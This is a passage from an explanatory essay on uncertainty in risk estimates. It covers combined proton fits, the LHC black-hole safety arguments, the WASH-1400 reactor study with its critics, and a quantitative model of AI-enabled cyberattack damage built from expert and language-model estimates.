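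Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) calculated the next-order part, which the 2025 prediction still took from electron–positron data, in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*. Their result of −101.6 ± 0.6 is 1.4 standard deviations from the 2025 value but 4.6 from values based on data without CMD-3. The two methods therefore still disagree, as do the electron–positron experiments with one another. The Fermilab measurement is now 4.3 times more precise than the prediction, so the prediction's uncertainty limits the search for new particles.

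### Combining fits of the proton

The Theory Initiative could drop the conflicting data because it had another method. Nearly every prediction for the Large Hadron Collider requires parton distributions, and physicists have no comparable alternative to the fits that determine them. Several groups fit the distributions to much of the same data but make different choices, including how to treat the top-quark errors. The PDF4LHC working group combines their results into one set for general use.

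The working group's 2021 combination pools one fit from each of three groups: CT18, MSHT20 and a version of NNPDF3.1. Each fit contributes 300 replicas, which are random variants of its distributions spread according to its uncertainty. All 900 replicas count equally, so each fit has a weight of one third. The working group then compresses the pool into a smaller set, which physicists use to calculate a prediction and its spread.

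The variance of the pool is the average of the three fits' variances plus the variance of their central values. If all three fits have a standard deviation of σ and their central values agree, the pool also has a standard deviation of σ. Treating the fits as independent measurements would reduce it to 0.58σ, which would be wrong because they share so much data. If one fit lies 1σ from the other two, the pooled standard deviation rises only to 1.11σ. If it lies 3σ away, the pooled value is 1.73σ, and the outlying fit's central value is still 2σ from the pooled mean. Pooling therefore includes the disagreement in the uncertainty, but a one-standard-deviation range need not contain every fit's central value.

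Before combining their results, the groups ran test fits with nearly the same data and theoretical settings. The results moved closer together but still differed by about one standard deviation in places. The groups' methods can cause such differences. NNPDF represents the distributions with neural networks, while MSHT uses formulas with adjustable coefficients. The groups also define their errors differently. A textbook error corresponds to a rise of 1 in the total χ², but MSHT allows a larger rise because its data sets partly conflict, which typically makes its errors around three times as large.

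Amoroso and colleagues report a study in which different methods fitted the same randomly varied copies of the data, with common theoretical settings, but gave only partly correlated results. In some of the most precise measurements, using a different set of parton distributions changes the answer by more than the stated uncertainty, and physicists have no agreed test of whether the sets are compatible. Amoroso and colleagues suggest that a more conservative approach would be to increase the uncertainty when sets clearly disagree.

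The pool also leaves out some fits entirely, including the ABM12 set that disagreed with the main Higgs prediction in 2016.

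## Collider safety and reactor safety: the chance that the analysis itself is wrong

When fits of the proton disagree, physicists know that one of them may be wrong. An analyst who estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion seldom gets such a warning, and nobody can wait for the catastrophe to test the estimate. The chance that the analysis contains a mistake may be much larger than one in a billion. Physicists faced this problem when they assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth, and nuclear engineers had faced it earlier when they estimated how often reactor cores would melt.

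### Why the collider should not make a dangerous black hole

Under some speculative theories of gravity, collisions at the Large Hadron Collider could create microscopic black holes. Physicists expect any such black hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. The collider's 2003 safety report relied on this expectation, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). But no experiment had confirmed Hawking's theory, and two physicists had proposed using colliders to test it. Critics therefore asked whether a safety case could assume it was correct.

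In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a fuller argument, which *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) breaks into three parts. The first is that several different theories imply that the black holes would evaporate quickly.

Even if black holes made by the collider did not evaporate, cosmic rays would already have made similar ones, because they have struck the Earth for billions of years, some with more energy than the collider can reach. This reasoning has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, while the collider could leave a slow one behind. But an electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth, and in known physics there is no way for it to lose its charge quickly.

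Finally, Giddings and Mangano supposed that the black holes were stable and neutral, and calculated how fast they would swallow matter. In some scenarios, consuming the Earth would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime. In the others, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the white dwarfs and neutron stars (the dense remains of dead stars) that astronomers still observe.

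The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found no risk from black holes or from the other hypothetical objects it considered. *The Black Hole Case* points out that the group used stronger language than the paper it relied on, by Giddings and Mangano. The group wrote that the black holes "present no conceivable danger", while Giddings and Mangano had conceded that in some scenarios the Earth might not trap black holes made by cosmic rays. Physicists have not published a probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference.

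### What a one-in-a-billion argument supports

Ord and colleagues did not claim to have found an error in the argument. They asked how much confidence any argument of this kind can justify. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The argument gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters for a decision is

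P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility that the report is sound then contributes just under one in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

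Nearly all of this total comes from the possibility of a flaw in the analysis, so a lower calculated probability would barely change it. If the report had given 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of 10⁻⁹, the total would still be about one in a million. For a common event, such as one with a 10 percent chance, adding one in a million makes no meaningful difference.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on P(not A) in the record of scientific mistakes. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. One statistical estimate put the rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors,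 mostly from rounding and copying. Even with lives at stake, hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong.

These figures come mostly from medicine, and Ord and colleagues accept that physicists may make fewer errors. A rounding error also rarely overturns a conclusion. The figures make one in a thousand a reasonable guess for P(not A), but they do not measure it for a carefully reviewed safety report.

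Ord and colleagues separate errors of theory, model and calculation, because the usual division into model and parameter uncertainty leaves out plain mistakes and failures of the background theory. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. A calculation error caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

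The closest precedent is the safety report for an earlier American collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. One worry was strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A key analysis in the report used about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times that bound.

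The argument turned out to have a gap. It relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but observers can exist only where their own planet has survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this and corrected for it. Their corrected bound was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure. Experts can therefore miss a flaw in an important safety argument, but finding one does not necessarily raise the estimated risk.

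### The probability nobody can calculate

P(X|not A) is the hardest term to estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table keeps the other numbers from the example, namely a reported risk of one in a billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
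| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Ord and colleagues agree that "we really have very little idea" what value to use for P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. They ask instead how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the world's population at the time. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, P(X|not A) × P(not A) must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is flawed, P(X|not A) must then be below 0.15 percent. They think nobody should assume such a low value without an argument for it.

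This moves the burden of proof to the people running the experiment, but it does not show that the value is above 0.15 percent. P(X|not A) is roughly the risk a well-informed person would assign without the argument, and that person would still know that the black holes are speculative. Ord and colleagues make a similar allowance for everyday acts. They see no reason to worry about dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove it is safe, because no plausible mechanism links it to the end of the world and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster. It is a matter of judgement how plausible a mechanism must be before this reasoning stops working.

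They answer two other objections more convincingly. The first is that doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. It could in principle, but when the estimate is already close to zero, nearly any alternative is higher. The second is that their own argument might be wrong. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that it is wrong and the reported one in a billion should stand, the overall estimate is still about one in ten million.

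Independent arguments reduce the problem, because the conclusion loses its support only if all of them fail. Ord and colleagues praise the black hole argument for this reason. If its three parts each had an independent one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that all three failed would be one in a billion. But the first two rely on the current understanding of black holes, so a single discovery could undermine both. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this is weak evidence about the estimates, because the same record would have been almost certain if the risk were one in a million.

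### The Reactor Safety Study

Reactor engineers work with larger probabilities and have data on many of the parts. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission set out to estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. About 60 people worked for three years under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to produce the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

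The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follows what happens next as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the break and the double failure occur together once in 10 million reactor-years.

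The weakest part of this estimate is its assumption that the two pumps fail independently. If a single cause, such as a fire, disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the chance that the cooling system fails rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single cause a common-cause failure.

The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It gave the uncertainty in its accident probabilities as a factor of five either way, or 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 for core melts. For the number of deaths in an accident, the uncertainty was a factor of four. The executive summary stated that the team was unlikely to have overlooked any accident that would significantly change the overall risk. It also put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 people at one in a million per year, the same as the chance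 of a meteor killing that many in a US city.

### What the Lewis review found

After a member of Congress expressed misgivings about the study, the NRC asked a group of outside experts to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called fault trees and event trees sound and thought the NRC should use them more. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated uncertainties were "greatly understated". They judged a factor of five too small but could not say what the right factor was.

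Lewis and colleagues objected that the study overstated the risk by ignoring operators' ability to improvise during an accident, but also understated it by probably underestimating common-cause failures. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error contributed almost nothing to the risk. And the study had examined only two reactors in detail, then applied the results to about a hundred without adding uncertainty for the differences between them.

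Their worst example concerned control rods, which shut a reactor down. The team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, given that a single rod fails one time in 10,000. If the failures were independent, the chance would be 10⁻¹². If one in a hundred single-rod failures also involved the other two rods, it would be 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, 10⁻⁹. The ordinary average would have been 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher.

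Neither average had any basis. The lower figure was absurdly low, and nobody had shown that the truth lay midway between the two figures on any scale. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They recommended stating bounds in such cases instead of a single number, and carrying those bounds through the rest of the calculation.

The reviewers all accepted that no tree can include every accident, but they disagreed about how much the omissions could matter. Some thought that unidentified accidents could multiply the risk by a small factor at most, because several hundred reactor-years of operation had revealed hardly any important new ones. Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the total risk of a core melt was well below the upper limit implied by operating experience.

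The nuclear industry's reviewers disputed the extent of the problem. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* examined the Lewis review alongside two critiques from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which US utilities fund, and found that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article comparing the study with operating experience, reports EPRI's view that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily by much. So even critics who thought reactors were safer than the study had claimed did not defend its error bounds.

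In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable. Staff could still use the study's methods to compare designs and rank accidents, but could not use them to estimate absolute failure probabilities without adequate data and either a stated uncertainty or a cautious bound. From then on, anyone who asked the NRC for the study would also receive the Lewis review.

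### Testing the assumptions that matter

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), the current edition of the NRC's NUREG-1855, sets out a procedure for dealing with doubtful assumptions one at a time. A PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment, the type of analysis that the Reactor Safety Study pioneered.

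Analysts first list the assumptions they made where experts have no agreed way to model something, such as how a pump's seals behave when they lose cooling. They drop from the list any that do not affect the decision. For each one that remains, they substitute a credible alternative and recalculate. An assumption is "key" if the alternative could change the decision.

Suppose the limit is 10 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years and the main calculation gives 6. A different assumption about battery life gives 7, and a different assumption about pump seals gives 12. Only the pump-seal assumption is key, because changing it puts the result above the limit. Nobody averages the 6 and the 12, although the 1975 team did average in the case of the control rods. The plant's owner can refine the analysis, change the proposal, or add protective measures and monitoring.

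The guidance also warns against overly cautious assumptions. For example, analysts often assume that backup batteries last only two to four hours, although operators could probably make them last longer. This makes power failures look worse than they are and can mask other accidents that matter more.

Analysts can leave a known hazard out of the assessment if even a deliberately pessimistic upper bound on its contribution to the risk is small. Otherwise they must include it, change the proposal so that the hazard no longer matters, or deal with it by other engineering means. For unrecognised hazards, the NRC supplements safety margins with several layers of protection and with monitoring after the decision.

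This procedure shows whether a decision would change under the alternatives that somebody has thought of, but it does not estimate P(not A). It also exempts "consensus" models, which are published, reviewed and widely used, from comparison with alternatives. That saves work, but experts can agree on a model that is wrong.

### What accident experience can check

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. This is the only large core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years of US power reactor operation. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number would be 0.25, and the chance of at least one would be about 22 percent. At the upper end of the study's range, the expected number would be 1.25. One accident is therefore consistent with the estimate, but fits the top of the range better.

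One event in 5,000 reactor-years is also consistent with many other accident rates. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year, which is wider than the study's range at both ends. The rate has not been constant, because engineers fixed the valve problem that the study had identified as the largest contributor to core melts in one type of reactor. Later data therefore come partly from reactors that differ from those studied. Including the 2011 Fukushima accident, in which a tsunami led to meltdowns in three Japanese reactors, would raise the observed rate, but the study covered only US plants, and three meltdowns with one cause are not independent events. The study put accidents that kill 1,000 people at one in 100 million per reactor-year, and 5,000 reactor-years are too few to test that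 estimate.

Experience is more informative about the study's structure. Lewis and colleagues had noted that the study ranked small coolant leaks, operating disturbances and human error among the important causes of accidents, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) priorities did not reflect this. All three played a part at Three Mile Island. NUREG-1150, the NRC's successor to the 1975 study, also listed failures that engineers had recognised poorly or not at all in 1975, including leaking pump seals and hidden dependencies between systems. It also included newly found ways to stop an accident, so not all the omissions had made the original estimate too low. Even with these additions, it advised caution about any core-damage estimate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

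## AI-enabled cyberattacks: a risk model with stated ranges

Nuclear engineers can look up how often pumps and valves fail, but no comparable record exists for the steps of a cyberattack, because criminals rarely disclose failed attempts and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses SaferAI's method to estimate, with ranges, how AI changes the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage for nine kinds of attack.

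### Six steps and four factors

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations and kept nine, favouring attacks that are already common and that AI seemed likely to help. The nine scenarios range from amateurs redirecting company payments with phishing emails to a leading state's cyber unit stealing missile designs.

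Second, the team splits each scenario into four factors: the number of groups carrying out such attacks, the number of attempts each group makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Third, it estimates all four for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. The team then picks a measurable sign of AI capability, asks experts how the factors change as that capability rises, and samples from their answers to get a range for the total damage.

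The chance of success needs the most detail, so the team models it using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining access to a network or moving from one machine to another. The team includes a tactic in the risk model only if failing at it would stop the whole attack.

### One ransomware scenario without AI

In the scenario that Murray and colleagues publish in full, a criminal group of about ten people exploits a flaw in a company's public-facing software. The group steals files, encrypts the company's systems and demands a ransom. Its targets have 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The table gives the estimates without AI.

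| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Gaining access | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining an administrator's privileges | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding important systems and data | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Moving to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
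| Collecting files | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping remote control | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Sending the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the systems | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Ransom, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of recovery | $0.3m | $0.65m | $1.5m |

The nine most likely percentages multiply to 6.4 percent. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would therefore succeed 128 times a year, causing $102 million in damage at about $0.8 million per success.

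Each input has its own chain of assumptions. To get ten groups, the team started with about 700 criminal "affiliates", who rent ransomware from larger gangs. It assumed that 200 of them are ten-person groups, that 40 percent of those attack companies of the right size, that 40 percent of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of these break in through software flaws. The share that both steal and encrypt data is particularly uncertain. Other sources reported data theft in 83 to 96 percent of ransomware cases, and a share that high would roughly double the number of groups. The team got its range of 1 to 40 groups by setting most of these shares low together or high together.

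The estimated number of attempts depends partly on another input, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The team made three estimates: 150 from the working time available to ten people, 350 from the known number of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a group needs to keep going. It chose 200, giving the first the most weight. The second and third assume that about 10 percent of attempts succeed. At the 6.4 percent the team calculated later, they would be about 550 and 625, both above the top of the stated range. Errors in the two inputs would partly cancel, because a lower chance of success implies more attempts behind the known successes.

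### From benchmark scores to attack estimates

To add AI to the risk model, the researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ordered by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies paid people to find. Its tasks have no reliable order of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank them in several ways, combined the rankings and checked some of the results with a human expert.

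Experts then imagined an AI system that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty and estimated each factor for attackers with full access to it. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study asked them about only the ransomware scenario described above, which required 50 estimates from each person, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. They followed the IDEA protocol, with an online workshop between the two rounds of estimates.

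For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of human experts. The team prompted the model to answer as each of five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst or a network defender. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The team used a single round because a second round did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The benchmarks often match the attacks only loosely. The team linked ransom negotiations to Cybench because strong encryption might affect the bargaining, but it conceded that neither benchmark was ideal. Experts in the workshop disagreed strongly about this step. Some thought a system that is good at hacking would also be persuasive, while others thought payment depends mostly on company policy and professional negotiators.

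Even placing a real AI system on the scale requires an improvised rule. The best BountyBench system the team knew of had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, and these ranks add up to 113. The team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the 15th would take the sum past 113. The system had actually solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones.

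The team calculated results for two levels of AI, the best systems of late 2025 and a system that has "saturated" both benchmarks by reliably solving all their tasks.

### How the ranges combine

For each probability, the team fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve confined to values between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of groups, it uses a related curve called PERT, which has a lowest value a, a highest value b and a peak at m. The mean of this curve is

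(a + 4m + b)/6

The team then ran the Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 draws. The table shows the results for the ransomware scenario, based on the language model's estimates. The spread is the 95th percentile divided by the 5th.

| Quantity | AI of late 2025 | Spread | Saturated benchmarks | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 3.7 to 58 | 16 | 5.1 to 64 | 12 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 to 588 | 8 | 72 to 712 | 10 |
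| Chance of success | 0.4% to 15% | 34 | 1.3% to 18% | 13 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28m to $1.8m | 7 | $0.38m to $1.5m | 4 |
| Total damage per year | $8.8m to $1.75bn | 199 | $30m to $2.9bn | 96 |

For the AI of late 2025, the high end of the 90 percent range for average yearly damage is about 200 times the low end.

Murray and colleagues looked for the factors that cause this width by comparing the distribution of the total with its distribution when one factor is known. They concluded that all four factors contribute similarly across the nine scenarios and that knowing any one of them would not remove most of the uncertainty. In the ransomware scenario, however, the spreads suggest that one factor matters more than the others. When independent factors are multiplied, the squared logarithms of their spreads roughly add up to the squared logarithm of the total's spread. For the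 AI of late 2025, the spreads of the number of groups, the attempts, the chance of success and the recovery cost combine in this way to a factor of about 200, almost exactly the spread of the total. On this rough measure, the chance of success accounts for about 45 percent of the width and the number of groups for 27 percent. With saturated benchmarks, these two shares are nearly equal.

### How much harm AI adds

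In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was for amateur phishing, and the reasons given in the language model's output were better personalised emails and faster research on victims. The estimates were significantly higher still for AI that saturates the benchmarks.

For the ransomware scenario, the most common sampled value of the total is about $103 million with the AI of late 2025 and $196 million with saturated benchmarks. The first figure is not directly comparable with the $102 million calculated without AI, because the $102 million is a product of most likely values, while the $103 million is the peak of a skewed distribution, which usually lies well below that product. Multiplying the most likely values with AI in the same way gives roughly $260 million for late 2025 and $590 million at saturation.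 These totals are only rough guides, because the team compares the means of the distributions.

In the same simple calculation, the chance of success rises from 6.4 percent to about 11 and then 14 percent. The number of groups grows from 10 to 12 and then 18, while attempts and damage change less. The team divided each scenario's increase among the factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's growth. For example, if the number of groups doubles and the chance of success rises by half, the total triples, and the groups account for 63 percent of the increase. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts was never the most important. Among the attack steps, AI helped most with running malicious code, gaining access and the final disruption, but this varied between scenarios.

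In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage unexpectedly fell when attackers gained access to the AI of late 2025. The language model's explanations mentioned clumsy tools that could mislead skilled attackers. But the team also found a statistical cause, because the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI. Suppose a quantity has a most likely value of 10 and a PERT curve running from 2 to 48, which gives a mean of 15. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the curve to between 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10 and the risk appears to drop by a third.

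### Human and language-model ranges

For probabilities in the ransomware scenario, the language model's estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. For quantities such as the number of groups, the language model's estimates were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying the estimates together gave a much larger increase in total risk with the human experts' figures than with the language model's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

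The two sets of results for late 2025 also assume different levels of AI capability. The human experts had judged fewer tasks, so their Cybench results assume a system that can solve a puzzle the fastest human team finished in 11 minutes. The language model's results assume a system that can solve a puzzle that took the fastest team 43 minutes. The human experts therefore expected a larger increase from a system that was weaker on this benchmark.

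The human experts' ranges also had longer upper tails, which grew as the imagined AI became more capable. The team considers this reasonable, since nobody has yet seen attackers use such a system. The language model's uncertainty showed no such pattern and was lowest for the AI of late 2025. Its five simulated specialists also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps only because one language model produced all their estimates. Some of those estimates even fell as the imagined AI became more capable. For example, the most likely value for the probability that a victim pays dropped from 34 percent for late 2025 to 30 percent at saturation.

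The human answers had problems too. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently overlooking the figure supplied. The team tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation was between 0.08 and 0.8 for the nine experts and averaged 0.38, so several did not widen their ranges much when they disagreed with their colleagues. This test does not measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong.

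In further tests reported in the methodology paper, the language model's estimates varied with task difficulty, shifted in sensible directions for stronger attackers and defenders, and changed by at most 3.6 percentage points when the team switched between comparable results on the two benchmarks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that both methods could be wrong even when they agree. Since eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates of the effect of AI, their ranges may well be too narrow and their totals too low.

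### What the ranges hold fixed

The table lists the main assumptions that the sampling leaves unchanged.

| Assumption | What the team does about it |
|---|---|
| The nine chosen scenarios | Discusses the choice, and varies the size of the target in two pairs of scenarios |
| One list of steps, all of them necessary | Discusses it but does not vary it |
| Independence between factors | Discusses it, and draws all values from one expert at a time |
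| Defenders who do not respond to AI | Discusses it but leaves any response out |
| The benchmark assigned to each factor | Discusses it, and varies the AI's score but not the assignment |

The nine scenarios cover only part of the total damage from cybercrime. The team had to narrow each one to make it specific enough to estimate, and covering more of the total would take many more risk models. The method also cannot handle entirely new kinds of attack, because there is no earlier record to start from.

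The choice of steps affects the estimate even for a familiar attack. The risk model for the ransomware scenario assumes that an attempt causes damage only if every step succeeds. By the most likely values, about 8 percent of attempts succeed in sending stolen files out, and 6.4 percent also encrypt the systems. In the other 1.6 percent, criminals have a company's private data, but the estimate includes no damage from these attempts. The team notes that at least one well-known gang now often skips encryption and relies on stolen data alone.

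The risk model allows for some dependence between steps, because experts judge each step assuming that the previous one succeeded and that the attackers have the same AI throughout. But in the model, a higher chance of success does not attract more attacker groups, though it probably would in reality.

Defenders could lower the total, since they can use AI too and would probably spend more on security if losses grew. Murray and colleagues left this out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. They also assume that attackers can bypass any safeguards built into AI systems, noting that even the leading systems remained vulnerable in 2025. Better safeguards would lower the estimates, and the team suggests adding the chance of bypassing them as another factor.

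The team tested the benchmark scale the most. They converted the best Cybench score into a task on that scale in three ways and got almost the same answer each time. This agreement supports the conversion, but not the judgement that hacking puzzles can be used to predict how many companies will pay a ransom.

The methodology paper expresses hope for top-level claims "with high confidence". The cyber report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions and suggests using them to compare risks and set priorities. The cyber report's more careful position is right, because the range spans a factor of 200 before any of these assumptions change.

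### Asking for the total directly

Some critics doubt that splitting an attack into steps improves the estimate. They would instead describe an AI system in detail to cybersecurity experts and ask how much damage it will cause. The experts can consider that profitable attacks attract more criminals, that defenders respond to losses and that the easiest victims may already have been hit. Multiplying separate estimates together leaves out these effects, even if each estimate is good.

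The modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. When experts estimate a total, each may imagine a different attack, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about the question. The modellers also cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which splitting up a question led to better estimates, though they accept that this may not hold for cyberattacks. Defenders also cannot tell from a single total which step to strengthen.

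Critics reasonably reply that if experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. A range built only from the steps leaves out that disagreement, because the organisers chose the formula that combines them.

The methodology paper recognises part of this problem, noting that experts who judge small pieces of an attack may have different routes in mind, so the combined result describes no real attack. The reply about explanation is stronger, because a decomposed estimate shows where people disagree even if its total is poor. It is still unclear whether the total is also better. The modellers would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct one to find faults in the risk model, but they have not yet had the time or money to consult enough experts.

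### Thresholds and broad bands

In a 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with a Bayesian network designed for setting risk thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. SaferAI also uses one, but mainly to organise its multiplication. The threshold design instead estimates how likely harm is to cross a set limit, and it includes defences in the diagram.

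Suppose the limit is $1 billion a year, and the chance of crossing it is 20 percent if companies fix software flaws slowly and 5 percent if they fix them quickly. If both are equally likely, the overall chance is 12.5 percent. If new evidence raises the probability of quick fixes to 80 percent, the overall chance falls to 8 percent. SaferAI's network cannot make every such update, because it lacks information such as how success at one step changes the chance of success at another. A fuller network could, but it would need many more probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues warn that experts struggle to give well-calibrated ones. Adding defences also does not help with attack routes missing from the diagram.

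The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) gives up some precision to search more widely for hazards. According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors using it examine an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessors trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. This should uncover pathways that a list of familiar attacks would miss, though Murray and colleagues think it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

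The framework then estimates the likelihood of harm by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. If these are 50, 10 and 2 percent, the result is 0.1 percent. The assessor places the risk in one of ten levels, using bands of likelihood and severity that span orders of magnitude, and does not report the 0.1 percent figure.

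Wide bands make it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement, but they can also hide changes that matter. If each band covered a factor of ten in dollars, the ransomware range for late 2025 would reach into four bands. The most common sampled value rose from $103 million to $196 million, but both values would fall in the band from $100 million to $1 billion, so a near doubling of the risk would not show.

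### Comparing the estimates with real losses

Murray and colleagues made one comparison with observed losses. Without AI, the ransomware scenario implies ransom payments of about $210,000 a year for each member of a group. The team estimated that about 3,000 people worldwide do this kind of work. If each earned that much, ransoms would total roughly $600 million a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million.

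The two figures are close, but the comparison tests only part of the risk model. It does not test the estimate of ten groups, because the calculation multiplies income per person by everyone in the trade. It also leaves out recovery costs, which make up about 80 percent of the damage, and it cannot test the effect of AI. A second comparison was less reassuring, because one convicted criminal had extorted $1.9 million in three years, an average of about three times the yearly income the scenario implies. However, convicted criminals may not be typical.

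No one has yet published a comparison of the ranges with losses from attacks that used AI. The methodology paper proposes recording predictions before controlled studies of AI uplift and comparing them with the results. It also says one of the ransomware risk models predicts that once AI saturates BountyBench, attacks per group will rise substantially, enough for security firms to notice. But in the language model's estimates for smaller companies, the most likely number of attempts rises only from 200 without AI to 250. Security firms would struggle to detect a change that small, especially since AI systems keep improving while the firms count attempts.

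## AI catastrophe: one argument rebuilt, and forecasts with no stated model

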